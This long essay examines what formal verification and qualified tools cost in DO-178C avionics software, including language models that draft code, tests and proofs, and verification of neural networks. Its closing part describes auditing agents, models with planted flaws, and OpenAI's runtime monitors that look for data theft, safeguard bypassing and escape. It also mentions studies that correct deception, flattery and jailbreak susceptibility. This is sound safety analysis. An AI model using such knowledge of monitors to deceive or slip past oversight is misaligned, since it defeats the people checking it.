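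Suppose a company spends 30 person-months on code reviews and low-level tests for each release of a flight-control program. A tool would cut this to 18, and adopting it would cost the equivalent of 40 person-months. Qualifying the tool on its own would take the company another 100 person-months. If a vendor does that work instead, puts the evidence into a kit and sells it to 20 customers for the equivalent of six person-months each, the company adds only four person-months of its own qualification work. Its qualification cost, q, then falls from 100 to 10. With only five customers, the vendor would have to charge each the equivalent of 24 person-months to earn the same amount.

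| | Company qualifies the tool alone | Kit with 5 customers | Kit with 20 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's share of qualification, q | 100 | 28 | 10 |
| Net saving after 10 releases | −20 | 52 | 70 |
| Breaks even on release | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Same, with later savings discounted at 8% a year | 36 | 8 | 6 |

The last row assumes one release a year. It shows why few companies would qualify an expensive tool for themselves, even for an aircraft that will fly for decades. Most of the benefit of sharing the qualification cost comes from the first few customers. After that, the 40 person-months of adoption work matter more than qualification, and a vendor can't spread that work across customers.

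Real cases differ mainly in upfront cost, which was small for Dassault's automated analysis and much larger for Airbus's unit proof. An investment as large as Airbus's makes sense only for a company that will use the process on many products.

### Why a large cut in one phase is a small cut overall

Halving the cost of a phase that accounts for 40% of a project's cost saves 20% of the total. A tool that works only on that phase can save at most 40%, by eliminating the phase entirely. If the tool can handle only three-quarters of the functions and halves the work on those, it saves 15% of the total.

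When several tools reduce the same cost, each one after the first saves less than it would alone. Suppose a code generator halves the cost of low-level testing, and a test generator then halves what is left. If low-level testing was originally 40% of the project's cost, the first tool saves 20% of the total and the second only 10%. Both vendors can truthfully claim a 50% reduction, but the second tool's smaller saving has to offset the cost of adopting and qualifying it.

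The Airbus team expected a 50% gain in design and unit verification. Assuming that work makes up 30% to 50% of the software's cost, the total saving would be 15% to 25%. The SCADE vendor's estimates imply a saving of 30% to 45% across all the software, including the parts unsuited to the tool, but before subtracting the cost of licences and training. A saving of 15% to 25% is therefore a reasonable guess for a large company with years of practice and mostly new code, though it relies on a forecast and an assumed share. A tool that replaces only some code reviews probably saves a few per cent. The percentage saved on the whole aircraft programme is smaller still, because its cost also includes hardware, flight tests and other work that these tools don't affect.

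### Cost figures for whole programmes

Some published figures do cover the whole cost of certified software. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) write in *ESBMC*, a survey of the model checker of that name, that certifying a complex level A system costs more than $25 million and typically takes five years or more. They put productivity at 3 to 12 lines of code a day and the cost at about $100 a line. They cite other works for these numbers but don't explain how they were calculated, and they call the cost per line an "industry estimate". As the survey discloses, Cordeiro leads the development of ESBMC and co-founded a company that sells a related product, and high certification costs strengthen the case for both.

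The numbers can at least be compared with others. The table assumes 220 working days a year and $1,000 to $2,000 per engineer per day.

| Figure | Software level | Lines per day | Implied cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camus and Dion, 2003: 16 person-years per 10,000 lines | B | 2.8 | $350–700 |
| Rockwell Collins, 2009, as used by Dmitriev and colleagues | C (as a benchmark) | 15 | $67–133 |
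| Dantas and colleagues, 2026 | A | 3–12 | $83–667 |

On these assumptions, $100 a line is near the bottom of the range implied by Dantas and colleagues' productivity figures. It is also well below the 2003 figure, although level A demands more work than level B. Tools may have made certified software much cheaper since 2003, but the difference could just as easily come from what each source counted. The sources may differ on whether effort includes requirements, integration tests and dealings with the authority, and on whether lines include comments and generated code. To show a trend, a company would have to publish its cost per line at one assurance level, counted the same way, over several products.

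Dantas and colleagues also repeat a claim, which they attribute to IBM's Systems Sciences Institute, that fixing a defect after release costs 60 to 100 times as much as fixing it during design. They don't say which projects the ratio comes from. Even if the ratio is accurate, an avionics company couldn't use it to estimate savings without also knowing how many defects would otherwise have survived its reviews and tests.

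#### Comparisons before and after

A better test would compare the full cost of similar programs developed with and without the tools. For formal methods, such evidence seems to be rare in any industry. In *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues say they know of only one cost-benefit analysis, a railway study that followed EU guidelines and covered financial and wider economic effects. They acknowledge that the other evidence of benefits is mostly qualitative. They also cite a comparison of one industrial project with 13 similar ones, which covered code quality and productivity but not cost.

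Most of the avionics cases lack good measurements of verification cost. The most careful measurements, from the CompCert experiments at Airbus, were of speed and code size.

Total savings are hard to measure, partly because nobody will pay to develop the same flight-control program twice. Bernardi and colleagues add that companies correct the bugs they find, so the failures those bugs would have caused never happen and there is hardly anything to measure. A company could still record hours by activity before and after it adopts a tool. It would have to include training, specialist support and several later releases, and it would have little commercial reason to publish the result.

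#### How the available evidence misleads

Published results probably make the average saving look larger than it is. A team that gives up on a tool after a year is unlikely to write a paper about it, and the teams that do publish often have specialists at hand and pick components that suit the method. Successes can also go unreported. A respondent quoted in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) says that some companies that use formal methods don't publicise what they have achieved.

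Many of the percentages come from people who sell or build the tools, and readers can lose track of that origin when others repeat the figures. For example, ter Beek and colleagues write that the work of Prover, a railway verification company, "shows" that formal verification can cut on-site testing time by up to 50%, but they cite Prover's own website. A reader who sees the figure in an academic journal could easily take it for an independent finding.

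Software growth distorts cost comparisons over time. If tools cut the cost per line by 30% while the program doubles in length, the total cost rises by 40%. The tools have made the extra functions affordable, but the budget alone would suggest that they failed. Test teams also now have better scripts, faster computers and automatic coverage measurement, so a saving measured against manual testing in 2003 would be smaller against testing today.

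### What holds companies back

Surveys of why companies don't use formal methods go back to at least 1993, according to Woodcock. The most relevant to aerospace is *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), which Rockwell Collins did for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It draws on interviews with 31 people at nine American organisations. Eighteen said their organisation's use of formal methods had increased in the previous five years, and two said it had decreased. Asked an open question about barriers, the interviewees made 120 comments, which the study's poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, sorts into categories.

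Garavel and colleagues ran a broader survey. They invited 170 prominent formal methods specialists from universities and all industries, and 130 replied. Each could select up to 12 factors that limit adoption. The categories in the two surveys match only roughly.

| Barrier | US aerospace, 2013: comments out of 120 | Specialists, 2020: share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of education or training | 27 | 71.5% |
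| Shortcomings of the tools | 20 | 66.9% |
| Poor fit with projects and working practices | 16 | 66.9% |
| Certification | 11 | 46.9% |
| Cost | 6 | 26.9% |

Cost comes last in both columns, even though the savings are so uncertain. But most of the other barriers also affect cost. A lack of training raises a, awkward tools raise t, and doubts about certification make q unpredictable. Davis also found that a lack of evidence that uses after the first cost less was not a barrier. That fits the cost model, in which the difficulty is how much a company must spend before it saves anything.

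Nearly 97% of the specialists in the 2020 survey thought that formal methods would definitely or probably make certification easier. Only 60% thought they would definitely or probably make software development cheaper, and 35% thought this unlikely or ruled it out. 15% expected formal methods to return a profit immediately, and 59% expected a profit in the medium and long term. The respondents are high-profile figures in the field, so the doubts of a third of them about cost are stronger evidence than the majority's acceptance.

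Neither group represents the industry. Davis selected organisations and people with a known interest or experience in formal methods. Of the 31 people, 11 worked for Rockwell Collins and only one for the FAA, so the study's account of certification authorities' attitudes is mostly based on applicants' impressions.

#### Skills

The interviewees wanted general education for managers, courses for working engineers, and more experts. Managers approve the initial spending, and in seven comments, interviewees said decision-makers did not see the advantage of formal methods over testing. Davis suggests adding formal methods to undergraduate courses, which would take years to help. Chiari (2025) still lists the steep learning curve as a well-documented barrier.

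Companies can reduce the need for training by hiding the mathematics. ter Beek and colleagues describe a tool at Amazon Web Services that works out who could access a customer's data. The customer marks each finding as intended or not, and never writes a formal specification. By late 2022, this tool and related services were sending more than a billion queries a day to automatic provers. Collins Aerospace has tried something similar with tools that read the specifications its engineers already write. This approach moves the skilled work to whoever builds the tool, and it suits recurring questions. Engineers still need to think precisely when they state what a new flight-control function should do, whatever the notation.

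#### Legacy code

Much avionics software is a revision of approved software. A respondent to Garavel and colleagues' survey observed that some military applications do surprisingly well without formal methods, but that nearly all are new variants of systems already in service. For such a product, m is low because engineers recheck only what a change affects, and a is high because the old code has no contracts. At half a day per function, writing contracts for a program with 10,000 functions would take about 23 person-years, plus time to rework any code the prover can't handle.

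A company can write contracts only for the functions it is already changing and keep the tests for the rest. This spreads the cost, but the team must then maintain both methods, and each proof may rely on unproved assumptions about old functions. Airbus avoided much of this problem by making its process mandatory only for new in-house products.

#### Tool lifetimes

An aircraft can outlast several generations of tools. Many provers began in universities. One respondent in the 2020 survey saw "no business case for long term support" of academic tools, because companies need stability and researchers need to produce something new. The specialists disagreed about who should maintain the tools. About 36% wanted public research to stop at prototypes, while 39% wanted universities to develop usable tools because the market was too small for most companies.

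Users can maintain an open-source tool after its developers leave, but they need people who understand the code. Companies can also protect themselves by keeping their engineers' work separate from the tool. Airbus's engineers now write contracts in the company's own language, so if Airbus changes provers again, it should be able to keep the contracts and rewrite only the translator. It would still have to qualify the new prover and repeat the proofs.

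#### Authorities and uncertain acceptance

While the committee was still writing DO-178C, Cofer, Whalen and Miller called the effect of formal verification on certification "a major issue". Davis's interviewees raised the same issue soon after DO-333 appeared. They complained that formal methods earned no credit, that authorities were unfamiliar with the techniques and needed training to evaluate the evidence, and that nobody knew what qualifying the tools would involve. Authorities in different countries would also have to agree on the credit. Some interviewees wondered whether certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court.

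Such doubts can stop a project that would otherwise pay. Let p be the probability that the authority grants the credit. If it refuses, the company has spent a + q and must still do the work by hand, so the expected saving is:

pn(m − t) − (a + q)

In the invented example with 20 customers, the company breaks even on the fifth release if acceptance is certain. If the chance of acceptance is one in two, it needs nine releases on average, even without counting the delay to the aircraft. A cautious manager would want a larger margin, because the average doesn't reduce the money lost to a refusal on any one programme.

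DO-333 was meant to raise p, and it gave applicants and authorities a common set of objectives. NASA's case studies added worked examples, and the CompCert qualification announced in 2026 gives later applicants a precedent to cite. A company that claims no credit at first, as Rockwell Collins did with its model checkers, avoids the risk but keeps paying for the tests.

ter Beek and colleagues go further and call formal methods "an expected and required part" of developing safety-critical air and space systems. That overstates the position in civil avionics, where formal methods remain optional.

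#### Whether the gap is closing

In a 2020 survey of specialists, 68.5% thought the gap between academic research and industrial practice was narrowing, and 20% thought it was growing. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) side with the minority in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice*. They argue that many individual successes have not really changed how industry develops software, which is itself advancing quickly. In 2012, however, Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins argued that safety-critical and security-critical industries use formal methods widely, but that people overlook this because they associate the name with early prototypes rather than the tools that grew out of them.

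Huisman and colleagues write about software in general, where most companies can release a correction quickly, while Miller writes about industries where a late correction is very expensive. Incentives also vary within avionics. Airbus regularly develops new programs and can reuse its languages, loop templates and trained staff on each. A smaller company such as ESG probably has fewer products over which to spread the cost.

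## Language models as writers of certified code, tests and proofs

Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can draft requirements, C code, tests and function contracts in seconds. But drafting code is a small part of the cost under DO-178C. If verification takes 70% of the total, as Brahmi and colleagues say, requirements, design and coding share the other 30%, and free code would save only part of that.

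Drafting tests is worth more, because writing tests is part of verification. Sun and colleagues estimated that one function's low-level tests take two days. Suppose half a day of that is review, and a language model cuts the other day and a half to a quarter of a day. The team then saves 1.25 days per function. But a reviewer who can't ask the author why a test expects a certain value may have to derive that value again from the requirement. If the review then takes a full day, the saving drops to 0.75 days.

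### When a language model needs qualification

DO-330 has no special rule for AI. A language model needs no qualification if somebody fully verifies its output, but it does if its output replaces a check. For level A software, the rule works out like this:

| What the team does with the output | Qualification the language model needs |
|---|---|
| Reviews and tests generated C as if a programmer had written it | None |
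| Reviews every generated test | None |
| Has a qualified proof tool check generated loop invariants | None |
| Accepts the language model's verdict in place of a code review | TQL-5 |
| Also drops some tests because of that verdict | TQL-4 |
| Flies generated C that nobody has verified | TQL-1 |

Teams can already work in the ways described in the first three rows. The other three could save much more, but practitioners doubt that they are possible. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) concludes that no one can qualify an AI tool for certification credit without human involvement until the qualification standard changes. Charrier works for Wind River, which supplies embedded operating systems. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) calls qualification of language models under DO-330 "currently not feasible". Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells an AI tool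 that assists human reviewers.

#### The demands that fit badly

A tool that looks for not-a-number (NaN) faults might have an operational requirement to report every comparison that a NaN could affect. The developer of an ordinary analyser can design an algorithm to do this and explain why it works. A language model has no such design, so the evidence has to come from trials. Charrier asks whether it is even possible to estimate how many faults an AI tool would miss and how many false alarms it would raise.

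Planting known faults can partly establish how reliably a language model finds them. If the model misses a fraction p of faults, the chance that it finds all of N independent planted faults is (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the team would have to plant about 3,000 faults and the model would have to find them all. But DO-178C requires only confidence at least equivalent to that of the manual process. If human reviewers miss one fault in ten, a model that found all of 29 planted faults would be shown, with the same 95% confidence, to miss fewer than they do.

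This argument favours AI tools more than the usual discussion does, but it depends on the planted faults resembling real ones and the company knowing how many faults its reviewers miss. An authority would also have to accept a success rate, although it normally expects a tool to meet its requirements every time.

Repeatability is easier to achieve. Assistants usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs on the same function may give different verdicts. If a team turns off the randomness and keeps the same hardware and software, the same input should give the same output, although renaming a variable might still change the verdict.

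A team will find it difficult to archive the exact version of a language model that runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can change or withdraw it. The team could instead download a model and archive it with a machine that can run it.

Known faults are harder to handle in a language model because its mistakes may not follow a pattern that other users can search for. If the model misses a bug in one function, its developer usually can't tell which other functions would cause the same mistake, so a list of known problems does little to protect other users.

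The evidence required at higher levels would be even less informative. At TQL-1, tests must achieve MC/DC on the tool's code. The program that runs a language model consists largely of repeated multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of tests might cover all of it without showing anything about the billions of learned parameters that determine the output.

#### The case for qualifying one anyway

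EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, applies the usual rule for tool qualification to AI tools in approved organisations. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. Other tools should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't explain how to qualify a language model.

A narrow check at TQL-5 seems the most plausible first case, since that level requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool. Language models have improved a great deal since Seres's verdict in September 2025. Better performance would help in the trials, but it would not provide the design evidence missing at the higher levels.

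### Tests that cannot fail

Seres gives an example of what can go wrong when a team relies on generated tests. The function under test converts a reading from a sensor circuit into a temperature. The generated test calls it with the value 1,000 and gets the expected answer by calling the same function with the same input, so the comparison always succeeds.

Structural coverage wouldn't expose this test, because the test executes the function. A set of such tests could achieve full MC/DC and detect no errors. A reviewer should notice the problem in a short test, but might miss it among thousands of tests. One mechanical safeguard is to plant faults in the code and discard any test that never fails. That removes empty tests, but it can't show that the expected values in the remaining tests match the requirement.

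A similar problem affects automatic repairs. Critical Software has demonstrated AI repair of violations of the MISRA coding rules for C and C++, but lists as a limitation that a fix may pass the tests and still change the program's behaviour. Ordinary tools can at least check the coding rules. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used a conventional analyser, PC-lint Plus, to look for MISRA violations in C++ from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot. This check covers one of the six source-code reviews, and code that follows every MISRA rule can still compute the wrong result.

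Other projects would use language models to write requirements. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) proposes fine-tuned models that write both the high-level textual requirements and the low-level requirements in a design model. DO-178C relies on comparing these two levels. If the same model writes both, an error in interpreting the system requirements may appear in both, and the comparison would not reveal it. Charrier mentions using AI to work out what existing code is for and write requirements to match. This could help a company with old, poorly documented software, but requirements taken from the code will include its bugs.

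More therefore depends on human review, and people may do it badly. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system's output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Seres recommends that teams record which items came from a language model and whether a person has reviewed them, since otherwise nobody can tell them apart later. He expects continuous automatic checking to offset the cost of the extra reviews, but gives no figures.

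### Why proof suits language models better

A program can do part of the review of a proof. If a language model proposes a bad loop invariant, the proof fails and the team loses only some time.

The loop that finds the highest of a list of temperature readings, mentioned earlier for Airbus, looks like this with its ACSL annotations:

```
/*@ requires n >= 1 && \valid_read(t + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
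    ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> t[k] <= \result;
*/
int highest(const int *t, int n)
{
    int max = t[0];
    /*@ loop invariant 1 <= i <= n;
        loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> t[k] <= max;
        loop assigns i, max;
        loop variant n - i;
    */
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) {
        if (t[i] > max) max = t[i];
    }
    return max;
}
```

The contract at the top requires the result to be at least as large as every reading. A language model would write the four lines above the loop. The important invariant is the second, which requires "max" to be at least as large as each of the first i readings. The "loop variant" is a number that falls with every pass, which shows that the loop ends.

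Frama-C has to prove three things about the invariants:

1. They hold before the first pass. At that point i is 1 and max is t[0], so the only claim about a reading is t[0] ≤ t[0].
2. Each pass preserves them. The pass leaves max at least as large as before, so the first i readings are still covered. It also compares max with t[i], which covers one more.
3. They imply the contract when the loop ends. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i is also at most n, it must equal n, and the invariant then covers all n readings.

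Suppose the language model writes "k <= i" in the second invariant instead of "k < i". With readings of 20 and 25, the invariant would require 25 ≤ 20 before the first pass, so step 1 fails. If the language model supplies only the first invariant, steps 1 and 2 succeed but step 3 fails, because the limits on i don't constrain the temperatures.

The invariant "false" would pass steps 2 and 3, because anything follows from a false assumption. Only step 1 would reject it. A proof with one failed claim therefore cannot be treated as nearly finished. *AutoICE* (2025), a study of generating provable C, counts code as verified only after the tool has proved every goal.

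Once the proof succeeds, the invariant has no further use, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. The same applies to the individual steps of a proof. A company like Airbus already needs a qualified proof tool for unit proof, so it can use a language model to write invariants and proof steps without qualifying anything new. It still has to trust Frama-C's translation into logic and the automatic provers behind it, which are large programs. Lean and Rocq, which people use to write proofs step by step, each rely on a much smaller core to check every step.

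### What the proof tool cannot catch

The contract for the temperature function is too weak. It requires the result to be at least as large as every reading, but not to be one of the readings. A function that ignores its input and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, satisfies it. Frama-C would prove that function correct. The contract needs another line:

```
ensures \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && t[k] == \result;
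```

Even the improved contract may be wrong. Suppose a broken probe reads 9,999 and the requirement is to return the highest reading from a working probe. The code returns 9,999, as the contract specifies, and the proof succeeds. Only someone who compares the contract with the requirement will find the mistake.

A language model could also add a precondition that no input satisfies, such as n being both positive and negative, which would make every claim about the function provable. If the team also proves the functions that call it, those proofs will fail because no caller can meet the precondition, but a team that only tests the callers may not notice the problem.

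*From Natural Language to Verified C* (October 2026) treats code and contract as one problem. A proof can fail on simple code if the code doesn't expose the counters and limits that the prover needs, or if the contract requires something the code's structure doesn't support. Adjusting both should therefore make more proofs succeed, but it is dangerous in certification because weakening the contract is an easy way to make a proof succeed.

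A team can avoid this by having a person review the contract against the requirement first. The language model may then change only the code and the invariants, and a simple file comparison can confirm that the contract has not changed.

### Experiments on C code

Researchers have tested language models on contracts as well as invariants. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) used Frama-C and several automatic provers to compare five ways of producing annotations. Rule-based methods, including a Frama-C component that adds a check wherever a run-time error could occur, were more reliable than language models at producing annotations that the provers could prove. The language models wrote a wider range of annotations, but their results were less consistent.

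The comparison favours the fixed rules in one respect, because their task is easier. A rule can derive from the C language that an array index must stay within the array, but not that the spoilers must stay down in flight. The proportion of annotations proved is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a contract that imposes no requirements can always be proved.

*Seeking Specifications* (2025) gave a language model existing C code and a report from another Frama-C tool, such as the value analysis that Dassault used. The prompt asked for contracts that describe how the program behaves and told the model not to edit the code or write loop invariants. Contracts made this way can help engineers understand old code, but they can't serve as low-level requirements until somebody checks them against what the code was meant to do. *AutoACSL* (2026) similarly combines language models with an analysis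 of the program's structure. It notes that a claim the tool can't prove may point to a bug or to an incomplete contract, and an engineer may have to find out which.

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the experiment closest to avionics. It used benchmark problems from Lockheed Martin, including a monitor that compares three redundant signals and a signal integrator from flight software. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 each requirement in English with the matching C code, and used the ESBMC model checker for verification. Because the models were given the code as well as the requirement, the properties they wrote could have repeated the code's mistakes.

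The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that ran on their laptop, but excluded it because it could not perform any of the tasks. This failure matters for qualification because a company can archive only a model that it can run itself. All three models are old by late 2026, and companies can now download much stronger ones, so the result shows only that the smallest models of that time were inadequate.

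#### How much the proof work could save

Airbus's figures from 2020 give a rough limit on how much work a language model could save the company by writing loop invariants and finishing proofs. Of 3,315 C functions, 336 needed loop invariants and 75 had proofs that people had to finish. A model that did all of this work would help with at most 411 functions, or 12%. Assuming each takes half a day, it would save at most about 206 days, a little under one person-year.

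Contracts take more effort because every function needs one. At the same half a day each, 3,315 contracts take about 7.5 person-years. A language model could draft them, but people would still have to review them because the proof tool can't check whether they are right. If drafting takes no time and careful review takes a quarter of a day per contract, the company makes its larger saving here, about 3.8 person-years.

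A company without Airbus's library of invariant templates would gain more from generated invariants than Airbus would. Language models could also lower the cost of adding contracts to old code. In a survey that covers ESBMC's use with language models for invariants and bug repair, Dantas and colleagues still list compliance with safety standards among the open challenges.

### What authorities and standards bodies have done

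EASA's work on AI tools goes beyond its rule of thumb for them. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as one strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. The agenda for the agency's AI conference in August 2025 included a workshop on the subject as part of its rulemaking on AI (EASA, 2025). But most of EASA's published guidance covers AI that assists pilots and controllers or runs in the aircraft.

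Applicants do not have to wait for a new standard. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* allows alternatives to DO-178C and its companions if they meet the relevant requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety and have EASA's approval. EASA grants approval for a particular product or piece of equipment, so the first applicant to rely on a language model's verdict would have to make the whole case for it alone, much as Airbus did for proof under DO-178B.

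The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services*, reported in June 2025 by the aviation news service AIN (2025), is an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors. It doesn't govern the tools that applicants use. The FAA's AI roadmap is mainly about AI in aircraft and their operation, but two of its principles suggest that the existing rules for tools would apply. These are to work within current safety requirements, and to treat AI as a tool and assign responsibility clearly to people.

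The joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee that maintains the DO-178C documents has had priorities other than AI tools. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240* (2024) assigns it work on commercial off-the-shelf software, open-source software and evidence from past use, but includes no item on AI tools. RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* lists 26 public papers that clarify the standards, and none has a title about AI. In EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025), the committee identified documents that need updating, but the public summary doesn't name them.

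The most direct work on qualifying AI tools may come from outside aviation. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, points to the draft of ISO 22440, a standard on AI and functional safety, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An aviation applicant could use the appendix's methods but would still have to satisfy DO-330.

Charrier still treated credit without human involvement as an open question in June 2026, which suggests that there was no well-known precedent by then. Language models may already have helped to write certified software without this being publicly known, because a team that uses one only for drafts claims credit for its own reviews and tests.

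## Whether tools could make demanding assurance of AI systems affordable

People and ordinary tools can check C code drafted by a language model, but when a neural network is itself part of the aircraft's software, the applicant has to check the network. A neural network turns inputs into outputs by multiplying, adding and applying simple functions, using a large set of numbers called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples.

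Most of DO-178C's chain from requirements to code cannot be applied to learned weights. A team can still write a high-level requirement, such as "find the runway in the camera image", but no engineer refines it into low-level requirements that a reviewer could check the weights against. EASA acknowledges that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. The code that applies the weights can be reviewed, tested or proved correct in the usual ways, but it can run correctly even when the weights are wrong and the system misidentifies a taxiway as the runway.

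### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of those networks.

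Each of the 45 networks covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. A network takes five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property to prove is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

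Each network has 300 internal units. A unit passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A small example shows why this makes proof hard. A network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, and the claim is that it never exceeds 1. The range analysis that Dassault uses gives 0 to 1 for each unit and therefore 0 to 2 for the sum, so it can't prove the claim. Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves it, because on each side one unit gives 0 and the other gives at most 1.

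Every unit may need such a split, so 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex delays each split until the proof needs it. It proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found counterexamples to others. Each counterexample is an encounter in which a network violates the property.

This is strong evidence, because a proof covers every encounter in the stated range, which no number of simulated flights can do. But ACAS Xu is close to the best case for such proofs. Its inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "straight ahead" as a range of angles, and the original table shows what the network should do. Even so, proving a handful of properties doesn't show that the advice is good in encounters those properties don't describe.

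In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) take avionics as the benchmark for this research and conclude from it that a verification method should be automatic and sound, including for floating-point arithmetic. A proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers may not hold on the aircraft if the network scores two pieces of advice almost equally and rounding reverses their order. Urban and Miné also point out that most methods examine a network after training, and few address training or data preparation.

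Verification tools can handle much larger networks than they could in 2017. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and by 2025 the leading academic tools, such as α,β-CROWN, could handle image-recognition networks with millions. They typically prove that no small change to the pixels of a given picture alters the network's output. This helps against sensor noise, but each proof covers only one picture. Faster tools would not remove this limit, because nobody can write a formula for all the pictures that contain a runway. Large language models have the same problem and, with as many as hundreds of billions of weights, are also too large for these tools.

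### Standards that are still drafts

EASA asks for evidence about the data and the learning process to make up for the missing low-level requirements. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show how they selected and labelled the data. They also have to show that the data represent those conditions and that the network performs well on cases it was not trained on.

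EASA is building this into rules in stages. It divides AI into four levels, from systems that only gather and analyse information (Level 0) to systems that act with little or no human intervention (Level 3). The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or works alongside them. EASA proposed a third issue in June 2026. In November 2025, it had also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. It wants these to cover the aviation domains named in that law first and others later. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general specifications to the rules of each domain.

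The closest thing to a DO-178C for learned components is a process standard numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set up a joint committee for it in 2019. By August 2025 the committee had published a statement of concerns and a list of terms, and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. At the end of July 2026, a month after the target date, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft. Two of its companion documents, one with supporting information and one on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), have target dates in June 2027.

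Seven years is not slow for this field, since the committee behind DO-178C took more than six years to revise an existing document. But a vendor can't build a qualification kit for objectives that may still change. Until the standard is final, each applicant has to agree with the authority on its own evidence, as Airbus did for proof under DO-178B.

### Models that check other models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent of DO-178C for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, but they already automate much of the checking, usually with another language model.

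An auditing agent talks to the model under examination and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Petri, an open-source example, simulates situations that might lead a model to deceive or seek power, continues over several turns, and produces a score. A model-based grader only reads an answer and marks it. Developers use graders for judgements that a fixed rule can't make, such as whether a paragraph misleads the reader.

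Other tools check models while they run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors models that use tools. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

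DO-330 would ask the same questions of these tools as of a coverage analyser.

| Tool | What it replaces | What an undetected error would do | Evidence of its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Researchers probing the model by hand | Let a harmful tendency reach users | Trials on models with planted flaws |
| Model-based grader | People reading answers | Make scores wrong, perhaps always in the same direction | Comparison with human marks on a sample, where somebody has made one |
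| Activity monitor | Staff watching agents | Let a break-in or escape continue | Planted incidents could supply it; response times can't |
| Automated researcher | Researchers devising and testing training methods | Put into use a method that improves scores but not behaviour | Tests that the researcher never saw |

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an attempt to measure the error rate of auditing agents. They gave an agent a model with a deliberately planted flaw. Working alone, the agent found the root cause in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. These figures are probably out of date, because the models behind such agents have improved, but this is the kind of trial that a tool's users are expected to run under DO-330. A clean audit means little unless the auditor's miss rate is known, since a flawed model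 has a 58% chance of passing an auditor that finds 42% of flaws.

OpenAI's monitoring is one of the few cases with a published cost. Help Net Security reports that it adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors. That appears low compared with avionics, where checking may take 70% of the budget. But an avionics company pays to verify a release once, however many aircraft fly it, while OpenAI pays for monitoring whenever the model runs, so its cost grows with use.

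### Automated researchers at Anthropic

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and had a language model look for ways to correct other models. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct small models, most of which had two to seven billion weights.

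Each agent reads a shared literature survey, proposes a training method and writes it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, which is also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it.

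The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

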